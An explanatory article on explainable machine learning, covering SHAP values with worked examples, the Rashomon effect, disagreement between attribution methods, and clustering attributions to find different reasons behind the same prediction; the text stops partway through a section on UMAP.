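# When a model gives the same prediction for different reasons, and how to detect it

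## What does it mean to reach the same prediction for different reasons?

A machine-learning model can put two inputs in the same class while relying on different evidence for each. A model that screens for dementia may flag one patient because of a poor memory score and another because of a brain scan. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the study of why models produce their outputs, want to find such cases. In *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot*, Lin and Fukuyama (2025) hope that grouping patients by the evidence behind their predictions might reveal forms of a disease that need different treatment. The predictions for one group might also rest on evidence that no doctor would accept, such as an imaging artefact that happens to accompany the diagnosis in the training data.

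All of this happens inside one trained model, whereas the Rashomon effect involves many models that perform about equally well but rely on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) examines that effect in 93,510 comparisons between models.

### Scores, classes and attributions

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into classes. Each input, or *sample*, might be a patient record, an image or a prompt. The model receives it as a list of *features*, such as an age, a blood value or the brightness of a pixel, and turns the list into a number, the *score*. Samek, Montavon and colleagues (2020) describe the score in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* as the amount of evidence for or against a class, which a threshold then converts into a decision. With several classes, the model computes a score for each and picks the class with the highest.

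Converting a score into a predicted class discards a lot of information. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 give the same class, so the class doesn't show how far the score was above the threshold. It also doesn't show which features raised the score.

An *attribution* recovers part of this. It is a number that measures how much one feature raised or lowered the model's output for one sample. Samek and colleagues describe a network that predicts the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age. The network predicted low strength for one sample because of its low cement content and below-average age, though a large quantity of blast furnace slag partly offset them. A sample's *attribution vector* is the list of these numbers, one for each feature. When researchers report that a model had different reasons for two samples, they usually mean that the two attribution vectors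 differ.

### The Shapley value

Of the dozens of methods that compute attributions, the one that matters most here comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley devised a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game among its players according to what each contributed. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) treated the features as the players and the model's output as the payoff, and named the resulting numbers SHAP values, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations".

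The calculation needs a quantity *v(S)*, the output to expect from the model when only the features in the set *S* are known. With no feature known, *v* is simply the average output. With every feature known, it is the actual output *f(x)* for the sample *x*. Now reveal the features one at a time. The expected output moves in steps from the average to *f(x)*, and each feature receives the step that occurred when it was revealed. The size of a step depends on the order, since a feature revealed late may have nothing left to add, and so the Shapley value averages the steps over all possible orders. For feature *i* in a set *N* of *d* features:

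$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in square brackets is the change in the prediction when feature *i* is added to the already known features in *S*. The fraction is the share of all feature orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

Along any single order the steps add up to the whole distance from the average output to the actual one. Their averages therefore do so as well:

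$$\sum_{i\in N}\phi_i=f(x)-v(\varnothing)$$

Lundberg and Lee call this summation property *local accuracy*. Two samples with the same output therefore have attribution vectors with the same total, which can differ only in how that total is divided among the features. Lundberg and Lee also showed that, once *v* is fixed, no other additive attribution satisfies local accuracy and two further requirements: a missing feature has an attribution of zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes more, its attribution never decreases.

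### A worked example: A or B

Suppose a model has two input features, A and B, and outputs 1 if at least one is present and 0 otherwise. The features are independent and each is present half the time, so the four possible inputs are equally common. Three of them give an output of 1, so the average output is 0.75.

Consider the input (1,0), with A present and B absent, and reveal A first. Once A is known to be present, the output is certain to be 1, so the expected output rises from 0.75 to 1 and A receives 0.25. Revealing B then changes nothing. In the other order B comes first. B is absent, everything now hangs on A, and the expected output falls from 0.75 to 0.5, which gives B a step of −0.25. Revealing A lifts it from 0.5 to 1, a step of 0.5. The averages over the two orders are:

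- A: (0.25 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.375
- B: (0 − 0.25) / 2 = −0.125

They sum to 0.25, which is 1 minus 0.75, as the summation property requires.

B gets a negative value, even though its absence did not lower the final output, only because of the order in which B is revealed before A. At that point, the absence of B lowers the expected output. *Explaining a simple OR function*, a tutorial for the SHAP software package, which computes these values, illustrates the same case with an invented shipwreck in which all women and children survive and all men die. For a young boy, the values from a trained model were 0.385 for being young and −0.145 for not being female. These differ slightly from the exact figures because the average output in the tutorial's comparison data is 0.76.

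The input (0,1) mirrors (1,0) and gives (−0.125, 0.375). With (1,1), whichever feature comes first raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125. The SHAP package documentation lists the same values for this input, along with −0.375 for each feature when both are absent.

| Input (A, B) | Output | Attribution to A | Attribution to B | Sum |
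|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0.25 |
| (0,1) | 1 | −0.125 | 0.375 | 0.25 |
| (1,1) | 1 | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| (0,0) | 0 | −0.375 | −0.375 | −0.75 |

The output for (1,1) is *overdetermined*, meaning that either A or B alone would have been enough to produce it. A cruder method, which deletes one feature at a time and records the drop in output, gives both features zero because neither deletion changes the output. The Shapley value avoids that result because it also counts each feature's effect when it is added before the other.

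An analyst who wants to know why the model outputs 1 might average the attributions over the three inputs that lead to it. For A the average is (0.375 − 0.125 + 0.125) / 3 = 0.125, and for B it is the same. The resulting vector, (0.125, 0.125), is identical to that of the overdetermined case. For the other two inputs, one feature contributes three times that amount and the other counts against the result, so it would be wrong to conclude from the average that A and B each contribute a little to every positive prediction. Leaving out the overdetermined samples would make matters worse, because the average of the two remaining vectors is also (0.125, 0.125), which would then match no sample.

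### Explanation pathways and clustering

An *explanation pathway* is a pattern of reasons shared by some, but not all, of the samples that receive the same prediction. In the example, output 1 has three pathways: A without B, B without A, and both together. Output 0 has no separate pathways because every sample with that output has the same attribution vector.

Lin and Fukuyama (2026) use the word "pathway" in this sense in *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis*, where they test their method on artificial data much like this. One of their classes consists mainly of samples in which the first feature is positive and the second negative, or the reverse. They point out that pathways of this kind lie in the rule that assigns the classes, not in the raw data, so a plot of the raw data does not show them.

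With two yes-or-no features, a table can show the pathways. Real samples have many features with continuous values, and hardly any two attribution vectors are identical. Researchers therefore use *clustering*, which groups items by similarity without predefined groups. A typical algorithm measures the distances between attribution vectors and groups those that are close together. A feature that the model never uses has a SHAP value of zero, at least if it is independent of the other features, so it adds nothing to the distance between samples. If researchers clustered the raw data instead, that feature could dominate the grouping.

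An algorithm of this kind always depends on some setting for how close samples must be to be grouped together. In the A-or-B example, the vectors for (1,0) and (0,1) are 0.71 apart, and the overdetermined vector is 0.35 from each. If the algorithm joins any two samples less than 0.3 apart, it finds three groups. Raising the cutoff to 0.4 links the overdetermined samples to both of the other groups, so all the samples end up in one group.

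### Compared with what?

The groups also depend on the values chosen for unknown features before clustering. Calculating *v(S)* requires these values, which usually come from a comparison group of samples. The calculation above used all inputs as that group, and the shipwreck tutorial repeats it with others. When the boy is compared only with people who died, his youth receives the full credit of 1 and his sex receives 0. When he is compared only with survivors, his youth receives 0.14 and his sex −0.14. When he is compared only with young women, both receive 0.

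The exact values for all three positive inputs are as follows.

| Comparison group | Average output | (1,0) | (0,1) | (1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 0.75 | (0.375, −0.125) | (−0.125, 0.375) | (0.125, 0.125) |
| Inputs with neither feature | 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) |
| Inputs with output 1 | 1 | (0.167, −0.167) | (−0.167, 0.167) | (0, 0) |
| Inputs with both features | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

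The last row no longer distinguishes the three pathways. The model and samples are the same, but the three vectors are identical, so no clustering algorithm could separate them.

Even with the comparison group settled, there are two ways to fill in the unknown features. An *interventional* calculation, which the table uses, draws them from the whole group regardless of the known values. A *conditional* calculation draws them only from members of the group that share the known values. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree only when the features are independent. They differ in the third row. Among inputs with output 1, the absence of B guarantees the presence of A, so a conditional calculation gives an expected output of 1 at every step and assigns zero to every feature.

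Methods outside the Shapley family add further disagreement. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) discuss a function that returns the smaller of two numbers, with the input (1, 3) and a starting point of (0, 0). Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives all the credit to the first number, while a Shapley calculation splits it equally. They regard a preference for either answer as somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A claim that two samples received the same prediction for different reasons is therefore incomplete without the method and the comparison group.

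### Features, mechanisms and training examples

So far a "reason" has been an input feature. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) also covers two other senses. A reason can be a *mechanism*, the computation inside the model that produced the output, which researchers look for by attributing the output to internal components such as neurons or layers. A reason can also be the examples from which the model learned. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) adapted a technique from statistics that traces a prediction back to the training examples most responsible for it.

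Two samples can differ in one of these senses and agree in another. For example, a network might compute A-or-B by adding the two features and checking whether the sum is at least 1. It uses the same mechanism for (1,0) and (0,1), although their attribution vectors are far apart.

Conversely, a network can use different computations and still get the same attributions. Suppose a network has a third feature, C. When C is absent, the network takes the larger of A and B, and when C is present, it computes A + B − AB. Both formulas give the same result whenever A and B are each 0 or 1, so the output never depends on C, and SHAP values computed from the outputs alone cannot reveal the switch. Sundararajan and colleagues' principle of *implementation invariance* requires an attribution method to give equal attributions for any two networks whose outputs are equal on all inputs, however different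 their internals. This is sensible for questions about features, but it means that equal attributions are no evidence of equal mechanisms.

Networks can learn different algorithms for the same task. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) examines small networks trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. Some learn an algorithm called the "Clock", and others learn a qualitatively different one called the "Pizza". But *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports that the internal activity of both kinds of network forms the same flat disc, with over 99% of its variation in two dimensions. Whether the two mechanisms are different therefore seems to depend on the level at which we describe them.

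There may be no single correct description of how a model reaches a prediction. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. Many subnetworks reproduced its behaviour without error. The researchers also tested two algorithms as explanations of the computation, and both matched the network's internal states perfectly.

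A difference in wiring is weak evidence of a difference in mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter test. They gave five language models a copying task with common or rare words and extracted 75 *circuits*, sets of internal connections that seem to perform the task. The circuits for common and rare words looked different, but connections found only for one kind of word also helped with other kinds. In all but the smallest model, a shared core of connections recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues call this pattern "phantom specialization".

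They also checked that the test can detect a real difference. They trained small models to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue in the prompt. One rule was to copy a word from the prompt, and the other was to ignore the prompt and recall a memorised answer. In six of these models, disabling parts of the network confirmed that the two rules used different components, and the test detected the difference. Two prompts can therefore call for the same word, one through copying and the other through recall, which makes this a clear case of different mechanisms producing the same output.

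Two predictions can also rely on the same features but depend on different training examples. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (Bacha and George, 2025) mentions an attribution map that highlights the stripes in a zebra picture. The map does not show whether the model learned those stripes from zebras or from unrelated striped patterns. Predictions for two zebra pictures could have near-identical maps and still depend on different training images.

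Bacha and George also work through a case small enough to calculate exactly. A model must learn to add two features, but the second feature is zero in all but one of its training examples. Its prediction for a new sample that has only the second feature depends entirely on that one example. A sample that has only the first feature may get the same prediction without depending on that example at all. If the example were mislabelled, the prediction for the first sample would be wrong, but the prediction for the second would not change.

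### The model and the world

In all three senses, the reasons are facts about the model. If a program predicts rain from a barometer reading, attribution methods will rightly assign much of the prediction to the reading, because changing the reading changes the output. But moving the barometer's needle would not cause rain. Sarpong and Commey list confusing attribution with causation as a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings. They write that most attribution methods measure associations relative to a chosen reference, and that these associations are causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even more rarely.

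If a dementia model bases the same diagnosis on memory scores for some patients and on brain scans for others, it has two pathways to that diagnosis. This could be because the disease takes two forms or because only some clinics order scans. Determining which requires evidence about the patients themselves.

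## How does this differ from the Rashomon effect?

Suppose a second dementia model is as accurate as the first but never relies on brain scans. These two models would be an example of the Rashomon effect. They would make the same prediction for most patients, but only the first would have a pathway based on scans.

The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, which shows one crime from four conflicting perspectives. The statistician Leo Breiman applied it to models in his 2001 essay *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*. He observed that there is often "a multitude of different descriptions" of the same data with about the same error. In his example, a researcher looks for the best five of 30 variables to predict an outcome. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting formulas usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. Each formula would give a reader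 a different list of important variables.

### The Rashomon set

The *Rashomon set* makes Breiman's "about the same error" precise. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, write it as

$$R(F,f^*,\epsilon)=\{f\in F : L(f)\le L(f^*)+\epsilon\}$$

Here *F* is a chosen family of models, *L(f)* is the error of model *f*, *f\** is the best model in the family, and *ε* is the extra error the researcher will tolerate. If the best model is wrong on 10% of samples and *ε* is one percentage point, the set contains every model in the family that is wrong on at most 11%. Listing the whole set is rarely feasible, so researchers usually sample it by training many models.

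The definition of a Rashomon set limits only each model's average error. Two models that are each wrong on 10% of samples can disagree on up to 20% of them, if their errors fall on different samples. The definition also places no condition on the models' reasons, so two models in the set may make their predictions for the same reasons.

The Rashomon effect and explanation pathways can occur separately. If a dataset contains the same measurement twice, one model might use the first copy for every sample and another model the second. This is a Rashomon effect, but each model has only one pathway. Conversely, in the A-or-B example, every model that outputs exactly the right 0 or 1 for all four inputs computes the same function, so it has the same SHAP values and the same three pathways.

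### Four kinds of multiple explanation

An attribution depends on the model, the sample and the attribution method. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (Müller, Toborek et al., 2023) keeps the sample fixed and classifies comparisons by whether the model or the method changes. We get four kinds if we also include comparisons between samples, and cases where several parts of one input are each enough for the prediction.

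| Kind | Models | Samples | Methods | What differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation pathways | One | Many | One | The reasons for different samples with the same prediction |
| Rashomon effect | Many | One | One | The reasons of different models for the same sample |
| Several sufficient explanations | One | One | One | The parts of the input that would each be enough |
| Disagreement between methods | One | One | Several | The credit that each method gives to the same features |

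Some attribution methods rely on random sampling, so two calculations can give different attributions even when the model, sample and method are all fixed. Müller and colleagues found that the amount of sampling needed for stable results varied up to twelvefold between models, and that the default settings of a popular software package were too low for many of them. A researcher who doesn't check that the results are stable could mistake calculation noise for any of the four kinds.

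### Retraining the same kind of model

Explanations can differ between two training runs that are almost identical. Müller and colleagues trained 100 small neural networks on each of three datasets, covering dry beans, breast tumours and radar signals, and 20 larger networks on news articles. All networks for a dataset had the same design and received the same training data in the same order. They differed only in their starting weights, which are random numbers that training adjusts. The researchers kept the networks whose accuracy was within 5% of the best, which removed about half of the radar networks and almost none of the others.

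They then compared the attributions of each pair of networks on samples that both assigned to the same class. The networks' outputs were nearly indistinguishable, but with most attribution methods, the explanations were close together for some pairs and far apart for others.

Bensmail (2026), in *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels*, changed a training setting instead. Bensmail trained logistic regressions, which add up weighted features and convert the sum into a probability, to distinguish tumours from normal tissue by the activity of 1,000 genes. Bensmail split the patients into training and test groups in 100 different ways and, for each split, fitted a model at each of 100 strengths of *regularisation*, a penalty that keeps the weights small. This produced 10,000 models. A logistic regression of this type has only one best solution for given data and a given penalty, so within a split,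 only the strength of the penalty could make the models differ.

Models with strong and weak regularisation differed in average accuracy by only 0.21 percentage points, but they ranked different genes highest. HMGCS2 was among the top 50 genes in 73 of the 100 splits for strongly regularised models and in none for weakly regularised models. For CCK, the counts were 2 and 87.

This experiment is part of the EvoXplain project, which trains a model many times and studies the explanations as a population. The project's first version, from December 2025, looked for separate clusters, or "basins", of explanations. The results in the October 2026 version no longer support the idea of separate clusters for these models. A clustering algorithm did find two groups in every split when the attributions came from LIME, a method that fits a simple linear model around each sample. With SHAP values, it found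 between two and six. But when Bensmail arranged the models by strength of regularisation, the explanations changed gradually from one end to the other, which showed that the algorithm had divided a continuous range into groups.

Bensmail also simulated 50 researchers who each averaged the explanations of 100 of these models and reported the top 50 genes. HMGCS2 appeared in none of the 50 reports. In 43 of them, the list combined genes typical of strong and weak regularisation more fully than any of the averaged models did. The average explanation therefore did not match that of any model whose accuracy the researcher had checked.

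How much the explanations vary depends on the type of model and on what changes between runs. Bensmail trained gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, on the same data with different random seeds, and their explanations were nearly identical. Neural networks with different seeds mostly agreed too, but in 79 of the 100 splits the SHAP values separated two to seven of the 100 networks from the rest, some with almost exactly reversed attributions. The reversal may not be a real difference in reasoning, because adding the same amount to the scores of both classes leaves every probability unchanged but can change the attributions for one class's score.

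The widest disagreement came from a reconstruction of a published method for predicting which tumours resist radiation. Bensmail refitted it on 20 random selections from 915 tumour samples. On average, two of the resulting models shared only about nine of their top 50 genes.

The gene lists differed because the models differed, not because each model had been explained on different patients. When Bensmail explained one model on two separate groups of 40 patients, the two lists shared about 47 of 50 genes. The lists from two models explained on the same 40 patients shared about ten. This does not show that each model had the same reasons for every patient, because each list is an average over 40 patients, and two random groups of 40 would contain roughly the same mix of pathways.

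### Comparing families of models

*Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* compares models from different families on 24 datasets, using four types of tree-based model and one linear model, logistic regression. It counts only the test samples for which all five models predict the same class, which were 68.3% of the samples on average. For each of these samples, the study ranks the features by SHAP value for each model and calculates the correlation between the rankings of each pair of models. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

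The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and logistic regression. In one dataset on criminal reoffending, a tree-based model and logistic regression both rated the same defendants as high risk. The main factor was previous convictions in the tree-based model and age in logistic regression.

Part of the reason is mathematical. In a linear model with weight *w<sub>j</sub>* for feature *j*, the SHAP value of that feature is

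$$\phi_j=w_j\,(x_j-\bar{x}_j)$$

where *x̄<sub>j</sub>* is the feature's average value. No other feature appears in the formula, so the credit for one feature can never depend on another. In a tree-based model it can. For example, the best linear approximation to the A-or-B rule always gives A a value of 0.25 when A is present, while the exact rule gives it 0.375 without B and 0.125 with B. With a threshold of 0.5, both models put all four inputs in the right class.

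The study concludes that the model family, rather than chance in training, determines the explanation. Its main evidence is a control experiment on 20 datasets, in which the models had identical training and test data. Explanations from two runs of XGBoost, a gradient-boosted tree program, had a correlation of exactly 1.000 even with different random seeds, while the correlation between explanations from XGBoost and logistic regression was 0.369.

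That control is weaker than it looks because, as Bensmail points out, boosted trees are deterministic unless the program trains each tree on a random part of the data. XGBoost does not do so by default, and the study's main experiment used default settings. If the control also used them, the two XGBoost runs probably produced the same model, so comparing them would not show how much chance matters when training involves randomness.

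Other results from the same study also suggest a smaller effect. The average correlation between two neural networks was 0.55, only slightly above the 0.51 between a neural network and a tree-based model. With LIME instead of SHAP on five datasets, the gap between matched and mixed pairs shrank from 0.26 to 0.08. The SHAP values also came from different algorithms for trees and logistic regression, which could explain some of the gap.

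The models also differed in accuracy. Logistic regression was right on 79.2% of test samples on average and XGBoost on 82.7%. Bensmail treats models as interchangeable only if they are within one percentage point of each other, so by that standard these two would not belong to the same Rashomon set. The study shows that models can agree on a prediction without agreeing on the reasons, but it doesn't show how much of the disagreement comes from the type of model.

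### Disagreement between attribution methods

A single model can also seem to have several reasons for one prediction because methods calculate attributions differently. Müller and colleagues asked whether some pairs of methods always disagree more than others, which would let researchers account for the disagreement. They applied five methods, including SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients, to each of their networks and ranked the ten possible pairs from most to least similar.

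The answer depended on the similarity measure. Rankings for different networks were fairly consistent when based on the distance between attribution vectors, with average correlations between 0.69 and 0.95. The correlations fell to between 0.57 and 0.73 when the rankings were based on how many of the most important features two methods shared. No ranking held across all four datasets. Two methods that agree on one network may therefore disagree on another, even if it has the same design and accuracy.

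This kind of disagreement does not show whether the model treats two samples differently. A researcher looking for pathways has to use the same method for every sample. A second method can then show whether the samples fall into the same groups.

### Several sufficient explanations for one sample

A network might recognise a car in a photograph from its wheels, headlights or windows alone. In *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2024), Jiang, Khorram and Li measured how often this happens. They tested 13 image-recognition networks on 5,000 pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They divided each picture into 49 square patches and blurred all but a few. A *minimal sufficient explanation* is a set of patches that gives the network at least 90% of its original confidence when the rest are blurred, but not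 if any patch in the set is blurred too.

On average, the search found about 7 to 13 such sets per picture, depending on the network. Most contained five to nine patches. A heatmap gives each part of a picture a single attribution, so it would merge these alternatives into one image.

Jiang and colleagues distinguish two ways in which networks combine evidence. In *disjunctive* behaviour, a network needs only a few patches and can use any of several combinations. In *compositional* behaviour, it builds up confidence from many patches, and removing one lowers its confidence only slightly. To measure compositional behaviour, they removed patches from the sufficient sets one at a time and counted the smaller sets that still gave at least half of the original confidence. Swin-T, a transformer, had about 7,300 such sets per picture, compared with about 300 for ResNet50, an older convolutional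 network.

The cause was mostly the method the networks use to rescale their internal numbers during processing. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the usual method in two compositional networks with *batch normalisation*, which is common in convolutional networks, the number of alternative reasons for each prediction fell by almost 80%, with no loss of accuracy. Two networks can therefore be equally good at a task and still differ in how many alternative reasons there are for each prediction.

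The labels describe averages, and Jiang and colleagues note that any of the networks can behave either way on a particular picture. The types also overlap. ConvNeXt-T, a convolutional network with design elements from transformers, had many small sufficient sets and thousands of weaker ones. The two oldest convolutional networks had the fewest sufficient sets of all 13 networks, although the paper counts their type as disjunctive.

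If a network can recognise a car by either its wheels or its headlights, either is enough in a picture that shows both. When one is hidden, the network has to use the other, so it can predict "car" from different evidence in different pictures. A disjunctive network like this might therefore have several pathways that appear only when part of the evidence is missing.

### Multi-view theory

In *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (2020), Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li offered an explanation for why equally good networks learn different features. They wanted to understand why averaging the outputs of several networks improves accuracy, even when the networks differ only in their random starting weights.

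In their mathematical setting, each class has two features, or *views*, and either is enough to recognise it. For cars, these might be wheels and headlights. Most pictures show both clearly, but a small fraction *μ* show only one. A simple two-layer network learns from these pictures by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors.

At the start, the random weights happen to respond a little more strongly to one of the two features. Training strengthens that response faster than the other. Soon the network classifies most pictures correctly by that feature alone, which leaves few errors to push it to learn the second. It gets the remaining training pictures right by memorising random details in them.

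Allen-Zhu and Li proved that the trained network makes no errors on its training data but misclassifies about half of the new pictures that show only one view, because those pictures lack the feature it learned. If *μ* is the share of pictures that show only one view, the network's error is between 0.49*μ* and 0.51*μ*. Another network with different starting weights learns the other feature for about half of the classes, so the average of enough such networks covers both views and has an error of at most 0.001*μ*. For example, if 10% of pictures show only one view, a single network is wrong on about 5% of new pictures, and the averaged networks are wrong on at most 0.01%.

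They also proved that one new network can reach the same low error if it learns to match the averaged outputs, a technique called *distillation*. A single network can therefore learn both features, but ordinary training stops before the network learns the second.

The theory connects the Rashomon effect with sufficient explanations. Either feature is enough to classify most pictures, so equally accurate networks can each learn a different one. An ordinary network in this setting recognises nearly every class by one feature, so it lacks the second pathway that the data would support. It does have another pathway, because it classifies some training pictures correctly only by having memorised them. Researchers who look for pathways in the training data could find these pictures, but memorisation would not help the network classify new ones.

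The proof covers an idealised case in which the features are completely distinct, there are very many classes, and the network is much simpler than those in use. It also concerns accuracy, not attributions. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments with real images fit the theory, and averaging brought little benefit on artificial data without multiple views. Neither result shows that natural images have exactly this structure. The many sufficient sets that Jiang and colleagues found suggest that real networks often learn more than one view of a class, though overlapping sets may share the same decisive feature.

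### Does a pathway say anything about the data?

If researchers find a pathway in one model but not in equally accurate ones, one view is that they have learned only about that model. The choice of model family can create or remove pathways. For example, a linear model cannot have a pathway in which the credit for one feature depends on another, whatever the data are like. Correlated features can have the same effect. When Bensmail duplicated an informative feature in artificial data, this alone produced models with different explanations. If two genes carry the same information, a model's use of one rather than the other has no biological meaning. Müller and colleagues add that there are so many workable solutions that a researcher who trains only a few models is unlikely to find them all.

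The other view is that a pathway that works on new samples must reflect some pattern in the data, even if other models do not use that pathway. In multi-view theory, the clearest example, each network misses some features that do identify the class, so a feature's absence from one network is not evidence against it. On this view, studying one model can establish that a pattern exists, but not that it is the only one or that good predictions require it.

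Agreement between different models can strengthen the case for an explanation. The boosted trees in Bensmail's experiment gave high ranks to 13 of the 16 genes most typical of strongly regularised logistic regressions, but to neither of the two most typical of weakly regularised ones. In a separate check across 30 hospitals and other tissue sources, ten of twelve genes from the strongly regularised group distinguished tumours from normal tissue in the same direction at most of the sources, compared with five of twelve from the weakly regularised group. Bensmail nevertheless treats the genes as reproducible properties of the models, not as established biology.

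More data also makes the explanations more similar, up to a point. Poiret and colleagues selected the best three of 17 types of model for each of five datasets and trained them on increasing numbers of samples. The average SHAP values varied widely with fewer than 128 samples and gradually converged with more. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* argues that some of the gap between model families would remain even with unlimited data if the true pattern involves interactions between features. The two findings are compatible because extra data reduces the differences due to chance but does not enable a linear model to represent an interaction.

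Equal overall accuracy can also hide differences in which samples each model gets wrong. In Allen-Zhu and Li's setting, a network that learned wheels and one that learned headlights have the same total error, but they fail on different cars. Researchers who find a pathway can therefore compare models with and without it on the samples that belong to it. If the models without the pathway do worse on new samples of this kind, the pathway captures information they missed. If they do equally well, the same information is probably available through other features, and the pathway alone is no reason to think those samples are a distinct group in the world.

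## How does clustering SHAP values reveal the different reasons?

Researchers can look for pathways in a trained model by calculating SHAP values for many samples and clustering the samples by those values instead of by their features. If two clusters have the same predicted class, they may reflect two pathways to it. In 2025, Lin and Fukuyama tried this on artificial data with two built-in pathways to one class, so they knew in advance what the clustering should find.

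### How the method developed

The method began as a way to draw many explanations at once. In *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2016) explained a model that uses census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They drew each person's attributions as a strip of coloured bars and placed similar strips side by side. Marital status was the strongest predictor, which suggested to them that many people had reported a couple's joint income.

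The next year they ran a clustering algorithm on the attributions and called this "supervised clustering". Ordinary clustering is *unsupervised*, meaning it uses no labels, but here the labels influence the clusters indirectly because the model learned from them. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, applied the idea to 518 participants in an Alzheimer's study, using a model that predicted a cognitive score from the activity of 200 groups of genes. Their algorithm, hierarchical clustering, starts with each participant in a separate cluster and repeatedly merges similar clusters until only one is left.

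To judge the groups, they replaced each participant's cognitive score with the group average and calculated how much of the variation in scores remained. This share, *R*², is 1 when every participant has a separate group and 0 when all are in one group. In a good clustering, *R*² stays high for longer as the groups merge. Clusters based on the raw gene data did no better than random ones. Clusters based on SHAP values did best, ahead of those from an older attribution method that considers features only in the order in which each tree uses them.

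The comparison with raw data favors SHAP from the start. SHAP values add up to the output minus the average output, so two people with nearly the same SHAP values must have nearly the same predicted score. The older tree method has this property too, so comparing it with SHAP is fairer. But *R*² can't show whether clustering separates people who got the same score for different reasons, because merging two groups with the same average score leaves *R*² unchanged.

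One reason to cluster attributions instead of raw features is that attributions are all in the unit of the model's output, so a difference of 1 means the same thing for every feature (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018, *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*). Raw census data contain ages in years and capital gains in dollars, so two people whose gains differ by $1,000 are much further apart than two people whose ages differ by 40 years. Rescaling the raw features to a common range would solve the problem of units, but not the problem of irrelevant features. When Lundberg and colleagues clustered the attributions of 2,000 people from the census data, they could see distinct groups with similar reasons for their predicted incomes.

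Medical researchers soon took up the method. *Clusters in Explanation Space* (2019) used it to look for subtypes of cancer. Cooper, Doyle and Bourke (2021), in *Supervised Clustering for Subgroup Discovery*, applied it to symptoms reported by 2,479 people with COVID-19 and found 16 distinct combinations that simple rules could tell apart. *Clustering of disease trajectories with explainable machine learning* (2026) describes their procedure as four steps: train an XGBoost model, calculate SHAP values, reduce them to fewer dimensions with UMAP, and cluster them with HDBSCAN.

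Lin and Fukuyama used the same four tools in October 2025. They added a plot for problems with more than two classes and a test on data whose pathways they had designed. In April 2026 they repeated the test with three types of model.

### From a trained model to a table of SHAP values

A model can fit accidental details of its training samples, and its attributions for those samples would then partly reflect noise. Lin and Fukuyama therefore explained each sample using a model that was not trained on it. They divided the data into several parts, or *folds*, trained a model on all but one, and calculated SHAP values for the samples in the remaining fold. They repeated this for each fold, so that every sample had a set of SHAP values. With five folds and 1,500 samples, for example, each model would be trained on 1,200 samples and used to explain the other 300.

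These values still depend on how the data was divided, so Lin and Fukuyama repeated the process with new divisions and averaged each sample's values. An earlier paper, *Longitudinally monitored immune biomarkers predict the timing of COVID-19 outcomes* (2022), used similar averaging before clustering COVID-19 patients.

Averaging SHAP values across several models can produce a result that matches none of them, as Bensmail found with averaged gene rankings. Someone who wants to know the pathways of one model, such as a program in use at a hospital, needs SHAP values from that model alone.

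With more than two classes, each feature has a separate attribution for each class's score. Ten features and three classes give 30 numbers per sample. For 1,500 samples, these form a three-dimensional array (1,500 × 10 × 3). Clustering algorithms take a table with one row per sample, so Lin and Fukuyama *flatten* the array, writing all 30 numbers for a sample in a single row.

### UMAP: drawing a map of the samples

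A row of 30 numbers has too many dimensions to plot directly on paper. UMAP (McInnes, Healy and Melville, 2018) produces a two-dimensional map in which samples with similar rows should be close together.

UMAP starts by linking each sample to its nearest neighbours in the original 30 dimensions and weights each link by how likely the two samples are to belong together. In a crowded region, only very close samples count as neighbours, while in a sparse region more distant ones do too. UMAP then places the samples on a flat map and adjusts their positions until the links between neighbours on the map match the original ones as closely as possible.

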